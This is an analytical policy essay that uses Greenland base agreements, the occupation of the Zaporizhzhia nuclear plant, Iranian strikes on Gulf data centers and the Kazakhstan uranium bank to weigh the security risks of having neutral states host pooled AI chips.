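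At Davos in January 2026, Trump withdrew his threats of economic punishment against Denmark and its supporters and ruled out force. ArcticToday's *Trump touts 'total access' Greenland deal* (2026) reports that he and NATO's secretary general had discussed updating the 1951 agreement and banning Chinese and Russian investment. By May, the United States was seeking permanent military access to Greenland and a veto over foreign investment there, according to UNITED24 Media's (2026) summary of a New York Times report.

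The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed a new agreement on 22 September. It lets the United States expand its base at Pituffik and open bases at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, and it bars countries outside NATO from keeping forces or military installations in Greenland. The agreement has no end date, and an independent Greenland would have to remain in NATO and take over Denmark's obligations, according to ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026). Greenland's parliament approved it on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. Denmark's parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none, and only a diplomatic note was then needed before it could take effect, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026).

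Trump got more military access to Greenland, for longer, than the 1951 agreement had provided for, but he did not get ownership. Gore (2026), in *Explaining the U.S. Defense Agreement with Greenland and Denmark*, calls Trump's later statements that the United States "got" or now owns Greenland misleading.

A commentator quoted in Hinderaker's *Terms of the Greenland Deal* (2026) argues that the deal gives the United States an automatic right to further bases, because only the "implementation details" need mutual agreement. The published text, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, supports this only in part. If officials cannot agree within 90 days, the dispute goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. If the ministers also fail to agree, the clause gives the United States no right to build. Denmark could therefore keep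 refusing, but its ministers would have the threats of January 2026 in mind.

Greenland gained little money. The United States promised to favor Greenlandic companies for base contracts where it can, but Pele Broberg, leader of the opposition party Naleraq, complained of no economic benefit (Rasmussen and Jacobsen, 2026, *Greenland Parliament Ratifies Security Deal Agreed With Trump*). Denmark protected its sovereignty at some expense. RUSI's *Not for Sale* credits months of careful diplomacy for this and notes that Denmark allocated $13.7 billion to Arctic and North Atlantic defense in 2025. Denmark also had the support of European allies, which a neutral chip host might lack.

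The dispute is discouraging for chip hosts because the United States was pressing an ally that had already given it generous access. A rival that could use a host's data center on agreed terms might also come to want control of it, especially if it feared that the other rival would take control first.

### Whether high rent buys loyalty

The base agreements give little support to the idea that a host will stay loyal if a tenant pays enough.

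| Site | Yearly rent | What the host did |
|---|---|---|
| Manas | $17.4 million, then $60 million | Ordered closure in 2009, reversed it, ended the lease in 2014 |
| American bases in the Philippines | About $203 million offered | Senate rejected the treaty in 1991 |
| Camp Lemonnier, Djibouti | About $63 million | Kept the base and rented land to China |
| Chinese base, Djibouti | $20 million | Kept the base |
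| Pituffik, Greenland | None | Kept the base for 75 years |

A RAND study of political problems with access to American bases since 1945 found that hosts that granted access mainly for material benefits were the most troublesome. Rent probably doesn't make hosts disloyal, though. Tenants pay most where the host has other offers or little reason to want them, so the least reliable hosts may simply be the most expensive. Denmark received something more valuable than rent, since the alliance that used Greenland also defended Denmark.

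A neutral chip host would probably belong to this group. It couldn't accept a defense guarantee from one rival without looking like that rival's ally, so more of its compensation would have to be money. A joint guarantee from both rivals might help, as might annual payments from both, which either could stop after a breach. The total would have to exceed what a patron might offer the host to hand over the chips, which could be a great deal.

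### What a patron could buy

When Russia bid for the closure of the American air base at Manas, all it could gain was the Americans' departure. The United States moved its tanker aircraft elsewhere, and Kyrgyzstan kept an airport that it already owned. A base loses most of its military value when its operator's planes, crews and supplies leave, but AI chips keep much of their value if the new holder can unlock them and has skilled engineers. A patron that paid the host to hand over the chips would weaken its rival and gain the computing power, so it should be willing to bid far more than Russia bid for Manas.

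Payments for military bases are small compared with the value of the chips. The minimum rent for Diego Garcia is about half of one percent of the $31 billion worth of hardware in a one-gigawatt data center. A patron could offer a host many times that rent and still pay much less than it would for new chips, which it might not be able to buy at all.

Chips age faster than runways, which gives the rivals that own them some leverage. A host that wanted income for decades would need regular deliveries of new chips, and the rivals could stop sending them if it broke the agreement. That threat would matter to a government planning for the long term, but much less to a ruler who expected to lose power soon or to a patron that needed the chips for only a few weeks of training.

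## Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Russia used its army to take the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine in March 2022 and still holds it, whereas the great powers mostly relied on money and threats in the disputes over military bases. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has kept inspectors living at the plant since September 2022. An agreement to pool AI chips might also station inspectors at its data centers, and Zaporizhzhia is the best available evidence of how much protection they can provide.

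### The capture

Zaporizhzhia is Europe's largest nuclear plant. Its six reactors have a combined capacity of 5.7 gigawatts (World Nuclear News, *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs*, 2026). Before the invasion, the plant supplied a fifth of Ukraine's electricity (Connecticut Public, *Why a power plant is strategically important in the talks*, 2026). It stands on the Dnipro River beside Enerhodar, the town where most of its workers live.

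On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the IAEA's board called on Russia to stop all actions against Ukrainian nuclear sites. Russian troops attacked the Zaporizhzhia plant that night and controlled it by the next morning. Shelling set a training building on fire but didn't damage the reactors. No army had captured a working nuclear plant before. The Ukrainian operators kept the plant running with Russian soldiers on the site.

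Russia declared in autumn 2022 that it had annexed the surrounding region. On 5 October President Vladimir Putin decreed that the plant was Russian federal property and put it under a new company owned by Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (IAEA, 2025) records that the agency's board refused in November to recognize Russian ownership. Ukraine therefore kept legal title to the plant, much as the owners of captured chips would, but Rosatom remained in control of it.

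The IAEA had no team stationed at Zaporizhzhia when Russia attacked, so nobody knows whether one would have made Russia hesitate. The agency already inspected Ukraine's nuclear material regularly under a 1998 agreement, but those inspections didn't keep Russian troops away.

### What the inspectors can do

The first resident IAEA team arrived on 1 September 2022, almost six months after Russia captured the plant. The resident teams have always been small. In summer 2025 the IAEA had at most 14 people, all unarmed, across five Ukrainian nuclear sites.

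Part of the inspectors' job is to report what they see. They visit the reactor halls and control rooms, watch the staff test the emergency generators, and take their own radiation readings. The plant no longer has official contact with Ukraine's nuclear regulator, so without the inspectors the outside world would depend largely on Russian statements.

The IAEA's inspectors also verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material. Cameras, seals and automatic monitors send data to the agency's headquarters, and all of it arrived during the summer of 2025. Similar equipment could show whether somebody had moved or switched on the chips in a data center. Zaporizhzhia has not been a hard test of this monitoring, though, because Russia already has thousands of nuclear warheads and little reason to steal reactor fuel, whereas whoever seized a data center would want to use its chips.

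The IAEA's most useful work has probably been negotiating local ceasefires so that technicians could repair power lines. The ninth took effect on 5 December 2026 and let a crew fix a line on the northern side of the Dnipro, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026). Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reports that IAEA staff were there to observe. Russia and Ukraine might never have agreed on these repairs without a go-between that both accepted.

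In 2023, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called for Russian troops to leave the plant and for Ukraine to regain full control of it, but the agency has no means of enforcing this. Its inspectors also need Russia's permission to stay.

### Closed doors and delayed rotations

Russia decides which parts of the plant the inspectors see. Throughout the summer of 2025, armed troops kept them out of the western part of the turbine halls at all six reactors. The inspectors saw no heavy weapons elsewhere but couldn't confirm that there were none on the site. The plant had also barred them from its central warehouse since July 2024, so they couldn't fully check its supply of spare parts.

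The inspectors also faced less obvious restrictions. Security personnel sometimes stopped workers from speaking openly. When the inspectors asked about plans to connect the plant to Russia's grid, plant representatives called the matter confidential or said they had no information. On 12 July 2025, the inspectors heard roughly 1,000 rounds of gunfire inside the perimeter and near the training center. The next day, plant representatives reported a drone attack on the training center but did not let the inspectors see the damage.

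An occupier could keep inspectors out of a data center's server halls in the same way. The inspectors could not directly see what the chips were doing, but they could immediately report that they had lost access. That report would be enough to have the chips disabled if the agreement treated any unexplained loss of access as a violation and made disabling them the response. The IAEA has no comparable rule for Zaporizhzhia, where it has documented some closed areas for years without getting them opened.

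Replacing the team has been dangerous. During one rotation, a drone destroyed the rear of an IAEA vehicle, though the staff were unhurt, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear energy watchdog chief raises ‘serious’ safety concerns* (2025). In February 2025, fighting forced the IAEA to abandon another rotation, although Russia and Ukraine had both promised in writing that it would be safe. The replacements reached the plant a few weeks later through Russian-held territory, and Ukraine protested. Military activity delayed rotations again that summer. An occupier that controls the only safe road can decide when inspectors are replaced, and could refuse to let new ones in.

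### How the plant depends on its surroundings

A shut-down reactor still gives off heat, so electric pumps must keep cooling its fuel. Zaporizhzhia had ten high-voltage lines to supply that electricity before the war, according to the IAEA's *Update 343*. In November 2026 it had one, which fighting reportedly cut on the 25th, and the plant ran its pumps on diesel generators for 11 days.

This was the 28th time the plant had lost all outside power. The tenth loss lasted a month, from 23 September to 23 October 2025, and was the longest until then, according to AFP's *Major outage ended at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2025). Another lasted 18 days in August and September 2026. Nine losses occurred in the first 40 months of the occupation and 19 in the following 17, so the monthly rate rose about fivefold while inspectors were living at the plant.

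The plant can lose power without being attacked directly. In July 2025, debris from an intercepted drone fell on a distant substation and disconnected the plant for almost four hours. The IAEA's *Update 333* describes a power loss that December after attacks disrupted the grid across Ukraine.

The generators depend on diesel deliveries. After the outage of August and September 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the plant had been at risk of losing all power because its diesel was running low, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026). In November the staff turned off the heating and ran some pumps only part of the time to save fuel. The plant then received 100 tonnes of diesel, reportedly its first delivery since March.

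Cooling water is another weakness. The plant used to draw its water from a reservoir behind the Kakhovka dam, about 120 kilometers away. On 30 May 2023, Grossi presented the UN Security Council with five principles for protecting the plant. The dam, which Russian forces controlled, collapsed a week later and the reservoir drained. Ukraine and most outside investigators blame Russia, which denies responsibility. Grossi's principles included protecting the plant's outside power and essential equipment, but the inspectors had no authority over a dam so far away.

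Workers at the plant dug 11 wells, which together with two older ones supply up to 300 cubic meters of water an hour. This is enough while the reactors are shut down, but far too little to run them. The managers have designed a pumping station that might supply one reactor, or possibly two, but they don't expect to build it until the war ends. As a result, the Russian-held plant, which could once generate 5.7 gigawatts, has to import about 11 megawatts to stay safe.

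### The people who run it

The plant had about 11,000 workers before the invasion, and Russia could not replace them quickly. Rosatom runs reactors of the same general type in Russia, but operators have to learn the equipment and procedures of each unit. Some of the Zaporizhzhia reactors also contained American-made fuel that Rosatom's operators did not use at home.

The occupiers therefore pressed the Ukrainian workers to stay and sign contracts with the new Russian company. Russian forces detained the plant's director, Ihor Murashov, in September 2022 and released him a few days later, after Grossi intervened. Other workers have described beatings and torture. In February 2024 the Russian management barred everyone who still worked for Energoatom, the Ukrainian state nuclear company, from the plant. About 4,500 people remained, including staff from Russia and former Energoatom workers who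 had signed the new contracts.

The plant had enough staff to look after six idle reactors. In 2025 the inspectors found at least three authorized operators for each control room, but the plant's managers told them that they had trouble recruiting people so close to the front. Running all six reactors again would require many more trained people. The workers who refused to sign have therefore made the plant less useful to Russia, at considerable risk to themselves.

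A data center's staff would have less power to delay a captor than a nuclear plant's staff. A data center needs far fewer people than a nuclear plant of the same power capacity, and the United States and China both have engineers who run very similar chips at home. Replacement engineers would still need passwords and time to learn the network, and they might damage equipment if they hurried. The captor could threaten the old staff or their families into helping, as Russia was able to do in Enerhodar, so nobody who lives near the site should be able to unlock the chips alone.

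Plan A has staff destroy their chips before foreign troops arrive. The Zaporizhzhia workers could not safely do the same, because wrecking a reactor might have contaminated their own town. They kept the plant safe for whoever controlled it. Data center workers could destroy their machines with much less danger to their neighbors, but only if someone had given them clear orders and the means in advance.

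### Restart plans and peace talks

All six reactors were still in cold shutdown in December 2026, and the plant has generated no electricity since September 2022. In June 2025 Russia's nuclear regulator began inspecting Units 1 and 2 before deciding whether to license them. The inspectors heard that the licenses would probably require the plant to solve its power and water problems before a restart. The IAEA understands that no reactor will restart while the conflict endangers the site.

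Russia has still gained from occupying the plant, because it has deprived Ukraine of a large source of electricity and has something to bargain with. In April 2025 the United States proposed making the plant neutral territory under American control, according to Meduza's *Trump administration has proposed making Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant neutral territory* (2025). A draft American peace plan that November would have restarted the plant under IAEA supervision and split its electricity equally between Russia and Ukraine.

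None of this has produced an agreement. Russia rejected American control (Charter 97, *Russia Refuses To Hand Over Zaporizhzhya NPP To Full U.S. Control*, 2026). According to The Public's *Russia rejected the US proposal*, Russia instead offered to keep the plant and sell Ukraine cheap electricity, which Ukraine found unacceptable. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, ruled out running the plant jointly with Russia. Rostampour's *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (2026) reports that Ukraine still opposed both the American and Russian proposals in September 2026.

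Making a site neutral is much harder after one side has captured it, because that side has to give something up. Russia can also wait, since the idle plant costs it fairly little and will still be there in ten years. Whoever captured AI chips would have less reason to wait for a settlement. They could train a powerful AI system first, then offer the chips back in return for concessions.

### Using chips in place or taking them away

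Russia could not move the reactors to safer territory, so it has had to cope with damaged power lines and a drained reservoir. Whoever seized AI chips could use them where they were or take them home.

Using the chips in place would be faster, since a very large training run at a one-gigawatt site might take only a few weeks. But during that time the captor would need about 90 times as much electricity as Zaporizhzhia now uses. The host could cut the supply if it still controlled the power plants and lines outside the occupied area. Data centers that have backup generators usually store enough fuel for a few days at most. Without cooling, the chips would switch themselves off within minutes.

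Taking the chips home would free the captor from the local grid but would take longer. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so a million chips with their servers would weigh about 16,000 tonnes and fill about 800 trucks carrying 20 tonnes each. A large army could move them, but it would then need a gigawatt of spare power and suitable cooling at home. Unless it could spread the chips among existing data centers, getting them all working might take months. Meanwhile, the other rival could bomb the convoys or disable the chips remotely.

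This affects where a data center should get its power. An on-site power plant would make the data center more reliable in peacetime, but also more useful to an occupier. If it relied on distant plants instead, it would be easier to shut down after a capture, but a neighbor or saboteur could also shut it down at other times. The better choice depends on whether the rivals worry more about theft or interruption.

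Ukraine also has a reason to let crews reconnect Zaporizhzhia to power while Russia holds it, because overheated fuel could release radiation that harms Ukrainians, Russian soldiers and people in other countries. A data center that loses power merely stops working, so a rival whose chips had been captured would want the power to stay off. It might also attack the site, as others have attacked data centers in the Gulf. Inspectors could not expect to negotiate nine repair truces there, as they did at Zaporizhzhia.

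### Did the inspectors make the plant safer?

In the IAEA's *Update 310* (2025), Grossi called the agency's sustained presence at the plant essential to reducing the risk of an accident. Rostampour reports no radiation release or loss of reactor cooling, despite more than four years of fighting nearby.

The inspectors deserve only part of the credit, because several other things helped. The reactors were shut down, which the IAEA said made the situation less dangerous than if the plant had been generating electricity (UN News, 2025). The emergency generators worked, the staff stayed at their posts, and neither government wanted a nuclear disaster.

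The repair truces are stronger evidence. In September 2026 the plant was running short of diesel when a ceasefire allowed Ukrainian technicians to restore its power. Without the IAEA, Russia and Ukraine might have found another mediator, but the agency already had people at the plant and contacts on both sides. It probably shortened several outages, including some that could have become much worse.

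There is less evidence that the inspectors deterred attacks. Global Issues' *Attacks on Ukrainian nuclear facilities ‘must cease immediately’* (2024) describes direct military action against the plant in April 2024, while inspectors were living there. In May 2026 a drone struck a turbine. Direct hits have been fairly rare, but fear of an accident could explain that just as well as fear of witnesses. Attacks on the surrounding grid have meanwhile increased.

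The inspectors also rarely say who was responsible. Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) notes that Russia and Ukraine routinely blame each other. The IAEA usually refers only to "military activity". This caution is understandable because the agency needs both governments to cooperate and often can't examine the evidence. But inspectors at a pooled data center would have to say which rival had broken the agreement, because the other's response would depend on that finding. They would need secure records and permission to publish findings that offended the host or one of the rivals.

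Unlike the IAEA team, inspectors at a data center might be able to make captured equipment useless by withholding the code for a kill switch like the one in Plan A. The IAEA's slow progress at Zaporizhzhia was tolerable because Russia couldn't use the reactors anyway. But someone who captured chips could finish a dangerous training run long before a board of governments agreed on a resolution, so the chips would have to stop working as soon as the code stopped arriving. The code should come from outside the host country, so that an occupying army could not force an inspector to send it.

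## Data centers in the Gulf states under attack and under American conditions

In 2026, Iran attacked American data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, two small, rich Persian Gulf monarchies that also host American troops. Iran had no need to capture the data centers, whereas Russia wanted to keep the Zaporizhzhia plant. The two monarchies are the closest existing example of small states hosting a great power's computers. Iran attacked them largely because of their ties to the United States. The United States can also change the terms on which they get AI chips.

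### The strikes of March 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at neighbors that hosted American forces. It hit airports, hotels and oil and gas facilities as well as military bases, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

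On 1 March the attacks reached Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other organizations. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck a data center in the UAE at 4:30 p.m. local time, causing sparks and fire, according to its log and 404 Media. Late the next day Amazon confirmed that drones had hit two data centers in the UAE directly and that another had landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Fortune (2026). Fire crews shut off the power and the generators, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage.

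Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, which are separate data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. The drones disabled two of the UAE region's three zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the usual backup plans, which rely on a region's other zones to take over when one fails.

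About 60 Amazon services failed. The bank ADCB lost its app and its call center. EnterpriseAM, a business news service whose own website went down, reports that the outage also affected the ride company Careem, the delivery company Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay. Most of them were soon working again because they had moved to Amazon data centers in Europe, Asia or the United States.

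Amazon's own recovery was much slower. Iran struck the company's Bahrain operation again in the following weeks, and by early April the whole Bahrain region was offline. On 30 April, during a ceasefire, 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted and Amazon expected repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon had suspended billing there. According to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026), on 15 September Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

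Customers recovered faster than the data centers did because they could copy their data and rent other machines. The owners of pooled chips could back up their data too, but they might have nowhere to use it, because an agreement that put most of the world's AI chips in a few places would leave little spare capacity elsewhere.

### What Iran was aiming at

Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of its armed forces, said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Iranian news agency Fars said the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Amazon declined to comment on this, and that nobody has established whether the strikes affected any American military computing.

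Independent evidence supports part of Iran's account. Amazon is one of the companies in a $9 billion Pentagon cloud program, and several news organizations reported that the American military had used Claude, an AI model that runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. But a cloud company can run military and banking work on different continents, and no published evidence shows that the military work was done in the Gulf. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blurs this distinction by describing the same cloud as serving Gulf banks and processing targeting data.

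The physical evidence from March is also mixed. Two separate Amazon sites in the UAE were hit within a short time, which is unlikely to have been an accident. In Bahrain, Fars claimed a deliberate attack, but the drone landed near the data center and may have been aimed at something else.

Iran's later actions make it clearer that it regards data centers as targets. The Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region, including some owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. On 21 July they attacked Amazon in Bahrain again and claimed to have destroyed its main data hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Satellite images show extensive damage, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), but Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had already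 been offline for more than three months.

Iran gave two reasons for the July attack. One was again Amazon's work for American military intelligence. The other, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, was revenge for American strikes on the construction site of Iran's Darkhovin nuclear plant. If revenge was the main motive, it hardly mattered what the computers were doing, because an expensive American building was a suitable target.

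The United States has attacked at least one Iranian data center in return. In October, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that cables, data centers and AI facilities across the region could be next, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026). *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, describes the threat as conditional on any further American attack on Iran.

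### The planned campus in Abu Dhabi

Amazon's damaged data centers mostly served ordinary businesses, but the UAE is also building something much closer to a pooled chip site. In May 2025, during a visit by Donald Trump, it announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That is enough power for about five million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's present stock of frontier AI chips. The share would be smaller by the time the campus was finished, because the stock is growing quickly.

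The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a consortium of American partners led by G42, an Emirati AI company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. It will cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report.

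The first 200 megawatts, enough to run about one percent of the world's chips, were due in 2026. In mid-November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) still described them as due to start by the end of the year. The other 4.8 gigawatts are under construction or planned.

The war has changed those plans. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked by Iran during the war. The first phase will probably continue on the same site with more protection from air attack. The UAE now expects to spread the rest across the country instead of putting it all on one 26-square-kilometer campus. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

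### What the United States asked for in return

The United States controls exports of Nvidia's advanced chips, so the UAE needed American permission to buy them. In exchange, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers. Responsible Statecraft reports that G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, also had to phase out equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and sell their stakes in Chinese technology platforms. It calls this a loyalty test, which seems an accurate description.

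The United States approves chip sales in batches. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Thirty-five thousand chips would fill less than a tenth of a one-gigawatt site. The UAE therefore has to stay on good terms with Washington through many rounds of approval, and then more as the chips need replacing.

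The US government could stop the project remotely by refusing the next license or ordering OpenAI and Oracle to withdraw their software and engineers. The UAE would keep the buildings, the power supply and any chips that had already arrived. It could use those chips for a while, or threaten to let Chinese engineers use them, but it would probably give up any chance of getting more.

Other countries can interrupt supplies too. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz during the war, and ships from the open ocean must pass through it to reach most of the UAE's ports. Kahn also points out that 17 submarine cables carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa through the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement has renewed its threats to shipping. The UAE produces most of its own electricity, but partly from natural gas piped from Qatar.

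### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

On 20 November 2026, President Trump said at a White House news conference that he would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. He argued that China would otherwise take the data centers, and he wanted to keep their jobs in the United States. He had attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus 18 months earlier.

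Trump's threatened tax on overseas data centers is not yet a policy that anyone could apply. He admitted that he had not discussed the idea with his officials (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He named no rate, starting date or list of companies, and no order or law appears to have followed by early December. A new tax would ordinarily need an act of Congress. It is unclear whether the tax would cover Stargate UAE, since an Emirati company is building it.

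Trump said he would block a proposed data center in Finland, a NATO member. Being an American ally is evidently not enough to protect a host country from a change in American policy. A company deciding where to spend $30 billion has to take even a vague threat seriously, because the buildings would outlast several presidents, any of whom might carry it out.

Export controls are a more immediate danger to hosts because the president's officials can tighten them without Congress. The Express Tribune's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to several Southeast Asian countries. Chinese companies cannot buy these chips directly, so they have been renting them in countries that can. Those countries' governments broke no agreement by allowing this, but they may now find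 it harder to get the chips.

The UAE could reduce the danger of further Iranian attacks by moving away from the United States, but it would then risk losing its chips under American policy. Moving closer to Washington makes the chips more secure but gives Iran more reason to attack. A neutral host is meant to avoid this choice by siding with neither rival, but it would still have to get most of its chips from companies that one of them controls.

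### Why companies still want to build in the Gulf

The Gulf states are rich and willing to spend on AI. Their governments pledged more than $2 trillion in AI-related investments with the United States. Brookings notes that sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of a state, have let the UAE and Saudi Arabia buy into AI infrastructure while poorer regions could not. Cheap energy and quick permits also help them build it.

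Electricity is the scarcest input elsewhere, while the UAE can build power plants quickly. But *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the full campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now. Barakah, the country's only nuclear plant, produces roughly that much. A government that gave so much electricity to foreign companies would need to be confident that its own citizens wouldn't go short in the summer.

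Americans have meanwhile become less willing to live near data centers. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent opposed building one in their area. Another poll found opposition had risen from 49 to 61 percent in four months. Equipment is also short. Imports met 71 percent of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and the White House has since restricted foreign components. Trump's proposed tax would make companies build data centers where voters increasingly oppose them.

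These problems may be smaller than they sound. Brookings writes that the United States can still connect new sites to power about as fast as anyone, partly because developers put generators beside their data centers. It adds that data centers answering users' questions work better near those users, but those training new AI models can be almost anywhere. Training in the Gulf is therefore convenient but not technically necessary.

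The war hasn't driven investors away. The Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that work on the Abu Dhabi campus continued after measures to protect its workers, and that Humain still plans more than 6 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia. Private companies have more reason to hesitate, because insurance for data centers has become much more expensive and some insurers won't cover certain risks.

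### The security case against

Brookings objects mainly to concentrating AI resources. A thief, spy or hostile government could gain a great deal from one building that contains advanced chips, training data and the files of a finished AI model. The United States might also come to depend on its Gulf data centers as it depends on Taiwan's chip factories, and so have to promise to defend them.

That last concern applies even more strongly to pooled chips, because two rivals would depend on the same site and either might send troops to keep the other out, as Britain did in Iceland.

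Brookings would allow some data centers abroad, deciding which kinds of computing can safely go to which countries based on who runs the site and what the host government wants. For example, training the most advanced American model in Abu Dhabi may be too risky even if answering customers' questions there is acceptable. Pooled chips would be in the riskier category, because a captor would value them mainly for training.

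### Defending a data center from the air

Fences, guards and cameras protect a data center from burglars and saboteurs but not from aircraft. An attacker can disable the site without hitting the computers, because the chillers, generators and transformers usually stand outside. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, says that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline.

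The UAE is considering most of the available defenses for its campus, including missile and drone interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling systems. Some of the new data centers may go underground, and those holding the most sensitive data may go inside mountains in the country's north.

The UAE already had American Patriot and THAAD missile defenses in March, and drones still reached two of Amazon's data centers. Suppose that defenders shoot down 95 percent of the drones sent at a site and that each drone's fate is independent of the others. If an attacker sends 20, the chance that at least one gets through is

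1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Even at 99 percent, the chance would be about 18 percent for each such attack. One drone might destroy only a few chillers out of hundreds, so a large site could survive several hits. But an attacker can return the next night, and replacing specialized equipment takes months.

The scarcity of interceptors is probably a bigger obstacle to defending data centers than their price. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, roughly a hundred times as much as the drone it might have to shoot down, but this is little compared with the value of the chips in a one-gigawatt site. A government that runs short of interceptors during a war has to choose between protecting its data centers and protecting its cities, and the owners of the chips would have little reason to object if it chose the cities.

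Spreading the chips across several sites makes each attack less damaging, which is why the UAE is abandoning the single campus. Under an arms agreement, though, inspectors would have more sites to watch and thieves more sites to target. Burying the chips would make them harder to destroy, which would undermine plans that rely on a rival being able to do so.

### Would Iran have attacked a shared data center?

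Responsible Statecraft argues that the Gulf states made themselves targets by choosing the American side in AI. It notes that G42 was one of only two non-American companies on Iran's target list. The other was a cybersecurity company from the UAE. The list included no Chinese companies, although Alibaba and Huawei both run cloud data centers in the Gulf. Iran sells most of its exported oil to China, so it had good reason to leave Chinese property alone.

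This is some evidence that Chinese ownership protects a data center, but weaker evidence that holding both countries' chips would. Iran might have spared a shared site to avoid angering China. It might instead have attacked the American half, or decided that China would accept an apology and compensation. Iran showed that it was willing to hurt China to some extent when it closed the Strait of Hormuz, which cut off Gulf oil that China buys in large quantities.

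A shared data center could also be easier to defend against the charge that it served the American military. If inspectors from both rivals checked everything it ran, China could tell Iran that no targeting work took place there, and Iran would probably believe China more readily than Amazon. But that would help only against an attacker who cared what the data center was used for, and the attack in July suggests that Iran also wanted to punish the United States for something that happened elsewhere.

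Iran first attacked countries with American bases, and Stargate UAE is beside one of those bases. A host with no foreign troops would have given Iran less reason to fire at it, whoever owned the chips, but it would also have had fewer American air defenses.

A shared site would probably be safer from governments that are friendly with one of the rivals. It would be no safer from a group like the Houthis that had a quarrel with the host, and a war between the United States and China would remove most of the protection.

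The UAE could not host chips for both the United States and China now, even if it wanted to. It got its American chips by promising to cut its AI ties with China, and the new restrictions on Southeast Asia are meant to keep Chinese companies from renting such chips in third countries. American export policy currently penalizes serving both rivals, so the United States would have to exempt a neutral host before the first chips arrived.

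## The international uranium reserve in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan, which lies between Russia and China, has stored a reserve of uranium for reactor fuel since 2019. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, owns the uranium. The United States paid for about a third of the project, and Russia and China both agreed to let the uranium cross their territory. Kazakhstan became a host with the consent of all three powers, without having to side with one of them as the UAE did with Washington to get its chips.

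### What the reserve is for

Most reactors run on low-enriched uranium. An enrichment plant makes it by raising the share of one isotope, uranium-235, from 0.7 percent to between 3 and 5 percent. The same kind of plant can raise it to about 90 percent, which is suitable for weapons. A country that fears losing its foreign fuel supply therefore has a legitimate reason to build a plant that could also help it make bombs. The IAEA set up its Low Enriched Uranium Bank to give countries less reason to build their own plants.

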